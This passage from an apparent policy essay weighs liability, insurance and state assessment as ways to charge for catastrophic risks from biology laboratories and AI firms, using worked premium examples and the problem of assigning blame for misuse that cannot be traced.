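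Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, tries to preserve the incentive to reduce risk. If an AI company could not pay in full for a catastrophe it had caused, the other companies would pay the rest. A formula based on computing power, model size and revenue would set their shares, so a riskier company would owe more. Friedman hopes the companies would then watch one another and share safety tools.

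The plan works only after a court has found one company liable, and Friedman admits that it would lose its effect if courts rarely did so. It therefore deals with companies that can't pay, but not with harm that nobody can trace. Like the crude premium that Trout defends, the formula also measures a company's size better than its care.

### Insurance that pays on a defined event

An insurer could avoid having to establish the cause of harm by promising to pay a fixed sum whenever a defined event occurs, such as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. Some catastrophe bonds already work this way. But it is hard to choose an event that matches the damage. Tomei and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed millions of computers, as an example of how the two can diverge.

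The way laboratories buy such cover determines whether it encourages care. In the example with natural outbreaks, the chance of an outbreak is 2 in 1,000 a year, so cover of $1 billion costs $2 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the five laboratories divide the premium equally and laboratory A halves its own risk, the total premium falls to $1.8 million. A saves only $40,000 of the $200,000 reduction, so its incentive to reduce risk is as poor as under equal assessments.

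However, an insurer that covers all five laboratories saves the whole $200,000 in expected claims, so it has a good reason to inspect A and demand improvements. It can do this without knowing which laboratory caused a past outbreak. If five insurers each take a fifth of the risk, each saves only $40,000 and has less reason to act. A single insurer could also charge A more than E, but it would first have to estimate how much each contributed to the joint risk, as a state assessor would.

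Half of the premium would still cover natural outbreaks, which the laboratories can't prevent. The government could reasonably pay that half, since the coverage benefits the public whatever the source of an outbreak. The government and the insurer would then have to agree on how much of the premium was for natural outbreaks.

### Charging for joint risk in advance

Farquhar and colleagues regard the ability to charge for risk without identifying who caused a harm as a main advantage of state assessment. This advantage is real for accidents, because the five laboratories' risks can be added together. An assessor can estimate each laboratory's risk separately without having to find the source of a particular outbreak.

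Responsibility for misuse is harder to divide, because one discovery can make another more dangerous. Suppose two papers are harmless separately but together would help terrorists and cause $10 million of expected harm. Removing either paper would remove the danger, so an assessor could blame each for the full amount and collect $20 million. Charging only the second paper published would collect the right total, but research teams would then race to publish first. Charging each team $5 million could stop both from publishing if each paper was worth only $4 million, even though publishing one of them would have been useful and safe.

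If two AI models would each give an attacker the same help, withdrawing one would prevent nothing, because the attacker could use the other. A charge based on the difference each model makes would therefore be zero for both, even though the attack would be impossible without at least one of them. Gryphon used similar reasoning when it held that new flu papers added little danger because scientists had already published the methods. That may be true of each new paper, but charging on that basis could leave the whole body of work free of charge.

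The assessor also has to predict what malicious people will do. Suppose one expert thinks that ten groups might each have a 1% chance a year of attempting an attack, and that a new paper would add 1 in 1,000 to the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a successful attack caused the $100 trillion pandemic in the first example, the paper would add $10 billion a year in expected harm. Another expert thinks there is one such group, with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of trying, and that the paper would add 1 in 10,000 to its chance of success. These assumptions are not absurd either, but they put the expected harm at $10 million a year, a thousandth of the first estimate.

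Experience would do little to show which estimate is right. Even on the higher estimate, the paper causes an attack once in 10,000 years on average, so there is a 99.7% chance that it causes none in the first thirty. If an outbreak did occur, investigators might not be able to tell whether it came from an attacker, a laboratory or an animal.

The Institute for Law & AI argues for liability instead, because regulators who approve products in advance must decide which risks are acceptable while experts still disagree, whereas courts can wait until somebody is hurt. But an insurer has to set its premium before the accident, so it can't wait. And if nobody can trace the harm to an actor, the court won't have a defendant even after the harm occurs.

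A state can charge for untraceable harm where an insurer would charge nothing, but this isn't always an improvement. If the expected harm is $10 million, a charge of $1 million is closer to it than zero is, but a charge of $100 million is much further away and could stop valuable research. The case for a charge is therefore stronger for laboratory accidents, where there are at least some records to base an estimate on, than for the misuse of published work.

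The state could also make more harm traceable by requiring laboratories to deposit the genetic sequences of their viruses with an independent body before starting an experiment. Investigators could then compare those sequences with the virus from any later outbreak. China's refusal to share its records shows why the deposit has to come first. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for a similar safeguard, records that outsiders can audit before AI agents may take consequential actions. Better records would let courts assign liability for more of the damage and insurers price more of the risk. They would do little to trace an attack by a terrorist who had only read a paper, so the state would still have to estimate that danger itself.
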